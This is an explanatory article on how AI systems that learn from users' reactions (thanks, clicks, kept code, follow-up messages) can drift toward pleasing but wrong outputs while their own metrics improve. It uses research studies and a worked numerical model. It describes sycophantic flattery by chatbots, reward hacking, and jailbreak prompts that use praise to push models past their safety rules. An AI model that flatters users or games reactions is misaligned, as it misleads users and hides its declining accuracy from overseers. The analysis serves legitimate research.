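# Self-confirming drift when AI systems learn from users' implicit feedback

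## Learning from what users do

Most AI models learn from data that their developers gathered beforehand, and stop learning once people start to use them. Some systems keep learning by treating what users do with an output (click it, correct it, keep it, say thank you, walk away) as evidence of its quality and repeatedly adjusting to that evidence. This works only to the extent that users' reactions reflect the quality of the output. When they don't, a system can drift toward pleasing rather than correct outputs while its own metrics steadily improve.

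In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) set a small language model to work as a shopping assistant in a simulated online store. One simulated customer asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, but the customer said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. A second model, used only to score customers' reactions, gave this farewell 100 out of 100 with a confidence of 0.92. Overnight, the software trained the assistant on the attempt as an example of good work.

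The customer knew there were no loafers and was being polite. The reading model received only the request and the customer's next move and words, not a record of what the assistant had done, and the words were warm. Kongsilp could catch the mistake because the simulated store computes a true score for every attempt, which the experiment logged but kept out of the training. An assistant on a real phone has no such score. Kongsilp went on to measure how being thanked for failures affects a model over weeks of nightly training.

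### Implicit and explicit feedback

The customer's thank-you is implicit feedback, which is evidence about an output that comes from what the user does or how the user reacts, rather than from a deliberate rating. *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* (Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, 2018) distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback by the user's intention: explicit feedback is a deliberate and unambiguous assessment of how the system performed, such as a star rating, while implicit feedback is anything a user does for some other reason that a system can still use as evidence.

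The idea of learning from what users do is much older than chatbots. Kelly and Teevan's *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* surveyed thirty early papers and sorted user behaviours by purpose: examining (view, scroll, select), retaining (save, print, purchase), referring (copy, quote, forward), annotating, and creating something new. Most of the work studied examining, since a system can easily log selections and viewing time for every object a user interacts with.

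Web search is the classic example of learning from what users do. Someone types a query, gets ten links and clicks the third. The click suggests that the third link looked better than the ones the person read and skipped. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) proposed treating clicks as comparisons of this kind.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that chat assistants produce few clicks. They instead recorded mouse movements and used webcams to track where people looked in an answer. The user's next message is another source of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) adopt a scheme that separates praise from four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer was wrong, says so and supplies a correction,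 or asks for something that was missing. For example, the request "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is also a sign that the first plot was incomplete.

Coding tools have a more concrete signal, because the user either keeps the code or doesn't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the makers of the code editor Cursor track whether edits by their AI model, Composer, stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

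A brain-computer interface records neural activity and converts it into actions such as moving a cursor, often for someone who cannot move or speak. The implicit feedback may be behaviour on the screen, such as typing a letter and immediately deleting it. It may also come from the brain itself, since a person's neural activity changes measurably when they see a machine make a mistake.

Jannach and colleagues describe implicit and explicit feedback as a continuum. Saving a web page to a folder named "My Favorites" expresses a clear opinion, but people don't do it to inform the browser. Thanking a chatbot also falls between the two. The user is addressing the assistant about its help, but people also say thank you to end a conversation, and few mean it as a rating.

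Thumbs-up buttons are explicit feedback. So is the heart emoji that Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected from users of Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, although they call it implicit. The difference matters less here than it might seem, because a thumbs-up, though deliberate, records the same thing as a thank-you: that the user liked the answer. Neither establishes correctness, meaning whether the output did what the user needed, judged by the true outcome. Someone who asks about a drug dosage and gets a confident wrong number can sincerely press the button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but adds that user feedback can favour the more agreeable answer.

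### The loop

A system that learns from reactions goes through a cycle of five steps.

1. The system produces an output: it ranks links, answers a question, edits a file, moves a cursor.
2. The user reacts, or does nothing, which also leaves a trace.
3. Software reads the reaction and turns it into something a training procedure can use, such as a score or a yes.
4. The training procedure updates the system so that outputs with good readings become more likely.
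5. The changed system produces a new output for the next request, and a user reacts to that.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) formalizes this for chat. The model receives the conversation so far, *x*, and produces a response, *y*. The user then writes a next message, *o*. The system's current policy, π(*y* | *x*), assigns a probability to every possible response for each conversation. The update uses the triple (*x*, *y*, *o*) to change π.

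The third step is easy to overlook, and it is where the loafers went wrong. In search it can be a one-line rule that counts the click. In Kongsilp's system the reading model chooses among five answers: 100, 80, 20, 0 or "unclear". A 100 or an 80 turns the attempt into a lesson, with the 80 at half weight. A 20 or a 0 counts as a no, and an unclear reaction teaches nothing. Han and colleagues moved further from the raw reaction by training a model to predict the probability that a response would receive a heart, which gives them a number even for responses no user has read. In all these cases, the signal is the measured reaction that feeds the update, whether as a lesson or as a reward.

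Training cycles vary widely in length. Kongsilp's shopping assistant worked through 30 tasks a day and trained at night. Jackson and colleagues report turning billions of tokens of user interactions into a new version of Composer in about five hours, with regression tests before release. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a variant that updates after every user message.

The fifth step leads back to the second, forming a closed loop in which the system's outputs shape the data it learns from next. A model trained once on a fixed archive can absorb the archive's errors but cannot add new ones to it. If an assistant in a closed loop has picked up a habit of giving up early, it will produce more responses that give up early, and users will be reacting to those responses in the next round.

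The signal in such a loop is always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the copying of an answer as an observed stand-in for an unobservable preference. Han and colleagues likewise call hearts practical proxies and say they do not measure satisfaction directly. Even a perfect measure of preference would not be a measure of correctness, because people can prefer a wrong answer.

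### Three kinds of update

The simplest update is fine-tuning on accepted attempts. A judge decides which of the day's attempts are good enough to learn from, and training raises the probability of each step in those attempts. Formally, it adjusts the policy to increase the sum of log π(*y* | *x*) over the accepted pairs. This method comes from settings with a reliable checker, such as problems with known answers, where the accepted attempts are the correct ones. Learning from users replaces the checker with a judge that relies on users' reactions, but the training step stays the same. That step doesn't depend on whether an attempt deserved to be accepted, so if the loafers attempt passes, the assistant becomes slightly more likely to repeat whatever it did instead of buying shoes.

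Kongsilp trains only a small set of add-on weights and leaves the underlying model fixed. Each night's session also replays the 150 most recent training examples, each typically one step of an attempt. Replay protects good lessons from being forgotten, but it also repeats bad ones every night until newer examples replace them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward, a number assigned to each output. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model therefore also learns from poor outputs, and from how well each output scored. Training aims to maximize the expected reward, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. The model tries variations, and any that score well become more likely, including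 ones that no developer had in mind. User reactions can be one reward among several. Han and colleagues, for example, combined predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without a separate reward model. They run the same language model over its own reply twice, once with the original conversation and once with the user's next message added, and compare the probability of each word:

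log π(word | conversation, next message) − log π(word | conversation)

Both terms also depend on the earlier words of the reply. Training lowers a word's probability when the difference is negative, meaning that the word looks worse in hindsight, and raises it when the difference is positive. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet, wants only YES or NO, and complains after getting a whole sentence. The comparison should single out the surplus words. It also merges interpreting the user's reaction with updating the model, since the model being trained does the interpreting.

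A third kind of update recalibrates a brain-computer interface's decoder, the algorithm that turns neural activity into action. A simple decoder multiplies a list of neural firing rates *z* by a table of weights *W* to get a cursor velocity, *v* = *Wz*. The recorded activity shifts from day to day, so the weights can become inaccurate within days and need refitting. In a formal calibration session, the screen shows a target, the user tries to move the cursor to it, and the software finds the *W* that best maps the recorded activity onto the instructed directions.

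In ordinary use, nobody tells the user where to move the cursor, so the software has to guess the intended direction. If the cursor stopped on the letter R and the user selected it, the software can assume that the user wanted R all along, label the preceding seconds of activity "toward R", and refit *W* to those labels. This assumption is often correct. But if the user selected R by accident and didn't correct it, the labels are wrong, and the refit teaches the decoder to interpret similar activity as movement toward R. This procedure uses no reward, but it has the same weakness as the other two updates, because it substitutes an interpretation of behaviour for what the system needs to know, which here is the user's intention.

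### Why developers want these signals

Explicit ratings are rare. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at all. Liu and colleagues note that asking more often is disruptive. But users who give no rating still do something next, and the system can record it without bothering them. Two decades ago, Joachims and colleagues argued for using clicks because they cost less than explicit judgments, come in larger quantities and put no burden on the user, though they are harder to interpret. Developers of language models now have a similar source of feedback in enormous numbers of conversations, which they typically discard, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues.

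The other attraction of learning from users is realism. Companies usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues find that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Learning from real users removes the mismatch between simulated and real behavior. Han and colleagues similarly object that paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. When a model runs on a phone, learning from its user can also protect privacy, because the user's reactions need never leave the device. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from user conversations, predicts major gains from letting a deployed model keep updating on its own interactions, instead of training it on fixed data as in the paper's experiments.

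The argument from cost is hard to dispute. The argument from realism needs more care, because learning from real users avoids errors in simulating people but still leaves room for errors in interpreting their behavior. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that raising the reward leads by definition to a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. A reward that gives full marks to the loafers attempt does not meet that condition.

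### A name for the problem

"Self-confirming drift" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. It means movement away from correctness that the system's own later data fail to reveal, or even seem to support. Research on it appears under several names. OpenAI writes about sycophancy, where a chat model learns to please users. Jackson and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, write about reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to higher reward. Wang and colleagues use "selection bias" to mean that some responses draw reactions more readily than others, whatever the user thought of them. Research on recommender systems describes feedback loops, and research on brain-computer interfaces describes co-adaptation, in which the user and the system each change in response to the other.

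These names refer to several different things. Sycophancy is a behaviour, while selection bias is a defect in data that can exist before any model has trained on it. None of the names implies that drift is self-confirming. A model that learns to flatter can annoy its users, get bad reactions and unlearn the habit within a week. The drift is self-confirming only if the bad reactions never come or the system misinterprets them.

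## What a reaction reveals about correctness

A system can learn to be correct from its users' reactions if four things are true:

1. Users know whether the output was right.
2. Their reaction shows it.
3. The system can read the reaction.
4. The output affects the reaction only through its correctness.

If all four conditions hold, a favourable reaction is good evidence that the output was correct, and a system that earns more favourable reactions must be getting more things right. All four hold when someone asks a chatbot for a chart with a labelled y-axis, gets one without the label and complains, but in many ordinary exchanges at least one does not.

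### Where the premises fail

People can judge an answer when they can see the result. They are much worse at judging a tax calculation, or code that breaks only on unusual inputs, and often they asked because they couldn't work out the answer themselves. Kongsilp measured what happens over weeks of simulated use when users cannot see the outcome.

Even users who know an answer is wrong may not show it. Someone who asks three times for a bibliography in a particular format and gets the wrong format each time might give up and politely write "thanks, I'll take it from here". Silence is even harder to interpret, because people close the window both when they have their answer and when they have lost patience. A programmer might keep forty lines of clumsy code that almost work because fixing them would take more effort than living with them, and a system that counts the edits users keep would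 record a success. Clicks don't reliably show approval either. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

Even a sincere reaction can be hard to interpret, because people differ in how they react. Another study that Maghakian and colleagues cite found that older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. Software that uses clicks to measure satisfaction would rate older people as much easier to please.

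Finally, a user may dislike an output for reasons unrelated to its quality. Suppose someone asks whether they can still return a coat after the deadline, and the assistant correctly says no and gets a thumbs-down. The user may well believe the answer, and the software records the rating correctly, but the assistant still learns that it should have answered differently. The reverse happens with flattery, when users approve of a bad answer because it is pleasant. In web search, a link's position on the page similarly affects how often people click it.

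Some of these failures are more dangerous than others. Customers who thank every assistant regardless of what it does add noise, so the system needs more data to learn the same thing. But if customers thank some kinds of wrong answer more than others, the system can get more thanks by giving those wrong answers, and more data only makes it better at doing so.

### Recovering a reward nobody labelled

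*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) examines when a system can learn from reactions that aren't labelled as good or bad. Its opening example is a prosthetic arm that adapts to its wearer's control signals. The system sees a context *x*, produces an output *y*, and observes a reaction *o*, which could be a gesture, a sound or a recording of brain activity. The system never sees the true reward *r*, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong.

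They proved that the system can still find a good policy under three conditions. First, the reaction must carry some information about the reward *r*. Second, random outputs must usually be wrong. Third, the reaction must be independent of the context and the output given the reward (*x*, *y* ⊥ *o* | *r*). This means that once you know whether the output was right, knowing what the user asked or what the system answered doesn't help you predict the reaction.

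The proof is short. Take any rule that converts a reaction into a number between 0 and 1. Let V(π) be the share of outputs that policy π gets right, *m*₁ the rule's average number after right outputs, and *m*₀ its average after wrong ones. The policy's average score is then

V(π) · *m*₁ + (1 − V(π)) · *m*₀

Now subtract the score of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random:

(V(π) − V(bad)) · (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

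The independence condition guarantees that *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the same for every policy, so the second bracket is a constant. As long as it is positive, the policy with the higher score is also right more often. If the rule is crude and barely separates right from wrong, learning takes longer, but the ranking of policies stays correct.

The algorithm looks for the policy and rule that make this product as large as possible. But the product is also positive when both brackets are negative, which happens when a rule that gets reactions backwards is paired with a policy that does worse than random guessing. This is why random outputs must usually be wrong. With ten possible answers, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so a policy that is always wrong can fall only 0.1 below it, while a perfect policy rises 0.9 above it.

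Xie and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. The system guessed the digit and received a picture of a one if it was right and a zero if it was wrong, but it was not told that ones were good. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a system that saw the true reward for each guess.

Most of the later work tries to loosen the independence condition. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, consider a person who imagines a number while a computer displays its guess. A brain scan of that person reflects both the number on the screen and the person's judgement of it. Their algorithm allows the reaction to depend on the output, provided that the reaction doesn't also depend on the context. They also show that some such condition is necessary. If the reaction merely repeats the context and the output, two worlds with opposite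 rewards produce the same data, and an algorithm that succeeds in one must fail in the other.

Maghakian and colleagues make the opposite trade-off. Their method allows users to differ in how they react, but assumes that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the content. They tested this on an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. A version that recognised only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, drew about a third more dislikes than the existing system. Because people ignore most of what a service shows them, a dislike is as unusual as a like, and the algorithm could not distinguish the two. Adding indifference as a third state, and specifying that some reactions are definitely negative, removed the problem.

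*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for reactions that vary between users. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended them to multi-step conversations, but the proof assumes that a thumbs-up is a reaction to the quality of the final output, not to how it was produced. Maghakian and colleagues call the problem intractable if a reaction can depend freely on both the user and the content.

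### Tone and flattery

Flattery creates that kind of dependence. If two answers are equally wrong, the one that takes the user's side is likely to get more thanks, and how much more depends on the user. So *m*₁ and *m*₀ now change with the policy instead of staying constant, and a policy can raise its score by raising *m*₀, the score it gets for being wrong.

Suppose a plain-spoken assistant gets 70 of 100 requests right. Users praise 50% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so it receives praise 35 + 3 = 38 times. A flattering version gets only 60 right, but users praise 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so it receives praise 36 + 12 = 48 times. Ranking the two by praise would put the less accurate assistant first.

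Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer was wrong when all the system knows is that the user praised it:

P(wrong | praise) = P(praise | wrong) · P(wrong) / P(praise)

For the plain assistant, the share of praise that follows a failure is 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.38, or about 8%. For the flattering one, it is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.48, or 25%. Difficulty also matters, because praise is least reliable on the tasks where the system has the most to learn. If the plain assistant is given harder tasks and gets only 20 in 100 right, the same users will praise 10 successes and 8 failures, so 44% of the praise follows a failure even though the users are no more polite than before.

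The version of the theory that lets reactions depend on the output is hard to apply to this problem in a chat assistant, even though flattery is part of the output. Its algorithm learns a separate rule for interpreting reactions to each possible output, which requires many uses of the same output in different contexts. This is feasible when the only outputs are ten digits, but a chat assistant rarely writes the same reply twice.

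A deeper problem is that the theory doesn't require *r* to be correctness. It can be any hidden quantity that explains the reactions. If users react to whether they *believe* the answer is right, the proof still holds with belief as the reward, and the system learns to give answers that users believe. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train the reading rule with an objective that enforces the independence condition instead of assuming it. That may find a cleaner hidden quantity, but it can't establish that the quantity is the one the developer wanted.

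To study how much people reward flattery, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common it is in AI models (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). Across 11 leading models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said the missing bins meant visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

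Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit consensus was against them, and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot and discussed it for eight turns. Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. They were also 25–62% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

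A learning system compares outputs, so even a small advantage, such as this extra 9–15%, is enough to determine the direction of learning if it reliably goes to one kind of reply. Participants also often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so they were not knowingly choosing comfort over accuracy.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the wording was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on the quality ratings. People seem to reward agreement more than friendliness. In another experiment, participants read identical replies, but some believed that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People gave better ratings to the replies they thought were human, a difference that correctness cannot explain.

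The experiments collected ratings through questionnaires, which are explicit feedback, and people's behaviour might differ. They also lacked a neutral condition, because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The results therefore can't show whether affirming people raised the ratings, criticising them lowered the ratings, or both. In any of these cases, a system that learned from such ratings would move toward affirmation.

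### Praise and complaints in real conversations

Liu and colleagues studied how people react to chatbots without being asked for a rating. They labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, often by testing their limits. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and is closer to everyday use. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message was praise, complaint or neither (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74).

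Feedback was common, appearing in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, whole conversations, along with instructions and examples for finding user feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It found 69% when given short extracts that always ended in feedback, but in deployment the messages that contain feedback aren't picked out beforehand.

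For both WildChat and LMSYS, Liu and colleagues scored the quality of 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best, perhaps because people praise a good answer to a clear, demanding request. In LMSYS they were the worst. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A system that treated this praise as approval of the last reply, rather than an attempt to influence the next one, would learn to give in to jailbreaks. The study grouped the prompts using the unreliable automatic labels, so the exact differences should be treated with caution, but the jailbreaks were clear from reading the prompts.

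Training on these reactions had mixed effects. After the model Vicuna-7B was trained toward the LMSYS replies that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints, its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, stayed at 6.09. Its score on WildBench, which uses harder requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved on both tests, though its WildBench gain from the LMSYS data was tiny.

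If praise is rare and ambiguous, a system can rely on complaints instead. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with WildFeedback, a dataset of about 89,000 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled for user satisfaction. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. More than four in five had neither label, so a system that treats the absence of complaint as approval would learn mostly from users who expressed no view.

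DRIFT stands for Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training and is unrelated to drift in the sense of losing correctness. It treats a reply that a user complained about as the rejected reply in a pair. The model, given the complaint and an instruction to improve, then writes the chosen reply. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and the next round uses new replies from the updated model. Over two rounds, the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 58.3.

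Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with a method called SPIN, which they set up to imitate replies that had satisfied users. With SPIN, the smaller model's score dropped to 37.9. This may be because the replies were dated, rather than because satisfaction is a less useful signal than complaints. The replies in WildChat came from older GPT models. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model to imitate WildFeedback replies regardless of users' reactions, its win rate on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. DRIFT doesn't check that the new reply is correct. Its training assumes that a reply written after a complaint is better than the one before it, and the benchmarks rely on other language models' judgements of quality.

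There is still good reason to trust complaints more than praise. Praise takes no effort and is a polite way to end a conversation, while a complaint takes some effort and is usually an attempt to get a better answer. The main exception is when users complain about a correct answer because they didn't want to hear it.

### Learning from corrections

A system can learn from a click, at most, that the user preferred one thing to another. A correction also identifies the fault. If someone writes "the total is wrong, you left out February", the system can work out which part of the answer to change, and a checker with access to the spreadsheet could confirm that February was missing. The thumbs-down for the coat answer contains nothing to check. Corrections can be mistaken too, and a model that learns from them will pick up a wrong date from a confident user.

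Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the results. With the LMSYS data, Vicuna-7B scored slightly higher on MT-Bench when the rewrites used the complaint (6.68 against 6.53), but lower on WildBench (24.5 against 28.7). They suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely.

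The hindsight comparison of Kleine Buening and colleagues uses the content of the user's next message more directly, because it penalises the individual words that the message makes less likely. In one example, the assistant drafts an email to a teammate, the user asks for a formal, professional tone, and the penalties fall mainly on "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". A thumbs-down on the same email would not have shown which words were at fault.

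An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with definite answers. The MMLU-Pro gain is small, but it suggests that learning from follow-up messages doesn't have to reduce accuracy. When the model was trained on a random sample of WildChat, not selected for informative feedback, the MMLU-Pro gain disappeared and the score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

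Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an idealised argument for why the method works. Assume that users tend to write the messages that serve them best, and that the model updates on those messages as a perfect Bayesian would. Then the hindsight comparison for a whole reply equals

log P(*o* | *x*, *y*) − log P(*o* | *x*)

which measures how much more likely the user's message *o* became because of the reply *y*. Averaged over possible messages, this equals the user's own reward for the reply, minus a normalising term. So the method optimises what the user values, and if the user values flattery, that is included. When the message is "thank you, that's brilliant", the formula favours whatever kind of reply tends to produce such messages.

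The same mechanism can reduce flattery if users object to it. In one experiment, a simulated user disliked opening praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. In another, the model adapted to a user who wanted short, casual answers, and after 200 exchanges its replies beat the original model's more than 95% of the time. The judging model was told to ignore factual correctness, so these tests measured only style. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behaviour.

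When a user's next message was unrelated, such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email, the updates were usually close to zero, as they should be. But they were occasionally slightly positive, because the model treated a change of subject as mild evidence that the previous reply had been fine. If a user gives up on a bad answer and asks about something else, the model may therefore become slightly more likely to give that answer again.

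## When drift confirms itself

A single misread reaction changes a model very little, and later reactions may undo the change. Drift becomes self-confirming when four conditions hold together:

1. The signal favours some wrong outputs over correct ones.
2. Updates make those wrong outputs more common.
3. The data that the system collects next contain little evidence against them.
4. The people running the system judge its progress by the same signal.

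Suppose a travel assistant learns from its users' replies. People ask it whether forty minutes is enough to change planes at a large airport, and usually it isn't. "Yes, that's plenty" gets more thanks than "No, you'll probably miss it", so training makes the reassuring answer more common. Travellers who miss their connections weeks later blame the airline, and hardly anyone reopens the chat to complain. The company tracks the share of conversations that end in thanks, and that share goes up.

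Now suppose the users are frequent flyers who appreciate a warning. They thank the assistant more for the honest answer, and the same training makes it more accurate.

If the company counts the thanks but never trains on them, it overrates its assistant and some travellers still get stranded, but the assistant gives the reassuring answer no more often than it did at launch.

Travellers might also return to the chat from the departure hall and complain. If the software connects the complaint to the original answer, the next update makes the assistant give that answer less often. But the assistant can still get worse until the complaints arrive, and that may take many updates if it trains every night and people book weeks ahead.

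Finally, the company might compare a sample of answers with the airline's records of missed connections. The assistant would still drift, because its training would not change, but the staff could see the drift and stop it. Kongsilp could also see the drift, because every morning the shopping assistant attempted a fixed set of tasks that it never trained on, scored by the true outcome. The scores clearly showed a decline that was not visible in the assistant's own lessons.

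### How a small advantage grows

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. In the model, users react favourably to 70% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong but pleasing ones, and 10% of outputs are wrong at the start. In each round, the system produces many outputs, keeps those that drew a favourable reaction, and retrains until its new outputs have the same mix of correct and wrong as the ones it kept.

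Of the first 100 outputs, 90 are correct and the system keeps 63 of them. It keeps 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Wrong outputs are now 8 in 71, or 11.3%. The odds of a wrong output against a correct one have gone from 10:90 to 8:63, which is an increase by a factor of 8/7, and every later round multiplies them by 8/7 again. After *n* rounds,

odds of a wrong output = (1/9) · (8/7)ⁿ

and the share of favourable reactions is 70% plus a tenth of the wrong share.

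| Rounds of retraining | Wrong outputs | Favourable reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 71% |
| 10 | 30% | 73% |
| 20 | 62% | 76% |
| 30 | 86% | 79% |

Wrong outputs become the majority in round 17. By round 30 the system's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 14%, while the share of favourable reactions has risen in every round. That share never rises by more than about a third of a percentage point per round, so the change looks like slow, steady progress.

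Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a general version of this process. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which other developers can train on. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, and *r*(*x*) is the appeal of an output *x*, retraining on their choices gives

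new share of *x* = old share of *x* · e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r* over all current outputs)

Replacing e^*r* with the rates 0.7 and 0.8 gives the model above. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^*r* rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. This explains why the drift is slow while nearly all outputs are correct, fastest when correct and wrong outputs are about equally common, and slow again near the end. They also proved that only the most appealing of the initial outputs remain at the end, which in the 70/80 model are the wrong ones.

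When users choose among very many candidates, *t* rounds of retraining on their choices produce the same policy as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for moving away from the starting policy. Each round changes the policy only modestly, but the equivalent penalty weakens as the rounds accumulate.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with an image generator and a reward that favoured pictures of airplanes. Over repeated retraining, the generator produced more and more airplanes and its expected reward rose steadily. Image quality did not fall significantly, so someone inspecting the images one at a time might have noticed nothing wrong.

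### Which assumptions matter

The direction of drift in the 70/80 model depends only on which kind of output users favour. If they reacted well to 60% of wrong outputs instead of 80%, wrong outputs would fall to about 2% within ten rounds. The speed depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 35% and 40% would give the same path as 70% and 80%. Even a very small advantage would eventually make wrong outputs the majority. This would take 155 rounds if users reacted well to 71% of wrong outputs and 70% of right ones.

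Starting with fewer errors delays the drift less than one might expect. If 1% of outputs are wrong at first, wrong outputs become the majority in round 35, and if 0.1% are wrong, in round 52. With no wrong outputs at the start, the model would stay correct forever, but only because, unlike real systems, it has no way to make new mistakes.

The model also assumes that users never change how they react. But travellers who have missed a flight may stop thanking the assistant for its reassurance, and if the favourable rate for wrong answers falls below 70%, the drift reverses. The assumption that retraining reproduces the accepted mix exactly has less effect on the direction of drift, although in a small system chance could eliminate a rare wrong output or make it more common early on.

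Most importantly, the system trains only on its own accepted outputs. If half of each round's training data came from the original mix, which was 10% wrong, the share of wrong outputs would settle at about 11%. If only a tenth came from that mix, it would settle at about 39%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in real data limits how far a system can move, though its average reward still ends up higher than at the start. Checking correctness directly is more powerful, because checking just over an eighth of the outputs and discarding the wrong ones would reverse the drift.

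The model has only one kind of wrong output, which makes the problem look easier to detect than it is. Most real mistakes annoy people. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 90 are correct, 9 are plainly wrong and please users only 10% of the time, and 1 is wrong but pleases them 80% of the time. On average, wrong outputs then please users 17% of the time, far less often than correct ones. Retraining quickly removes the plain mistakes, and accuracy rises from 90% to 98% in two rounds. The pleasing mistakes then become more common, and accuracy falls to 96% after ten rounds, 86% after twenty and 62% after thirty. A developer who tested the system early would conclude that learning from users worked well, and one who compared average reactions to right and wrong answers before launch would see no reason to worry.

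### Self-confirming equilibrium

The word "self-confirming" comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to what that player believes the others will do, and those beliefs are right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) requires beliefs to be right only about what happens when everyone plays their equilibrium strategies. Players can be wrong about situations that never arise, because they never see anything that contradicts their beliefs.

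Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, describe a version with a single decision-maker, which is closer to a learning system. The agent repeatedly chooses an action *a*. A hidden state *s* varies at random according to a fixed distribution σ* that the agent doesn't know. The agent then observes a message *m* = *f*(*a*, *s*), which may reveal only part of the state. An action *a*\* and a belief μ\* form a self-confirming equilibrium if

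- μ\* gives probability 1 to distributions that would produce the same long-run messages as σ* when the agent chooses *a*\*, and
- *a*\* has the highest expected payoff according to μ\*.

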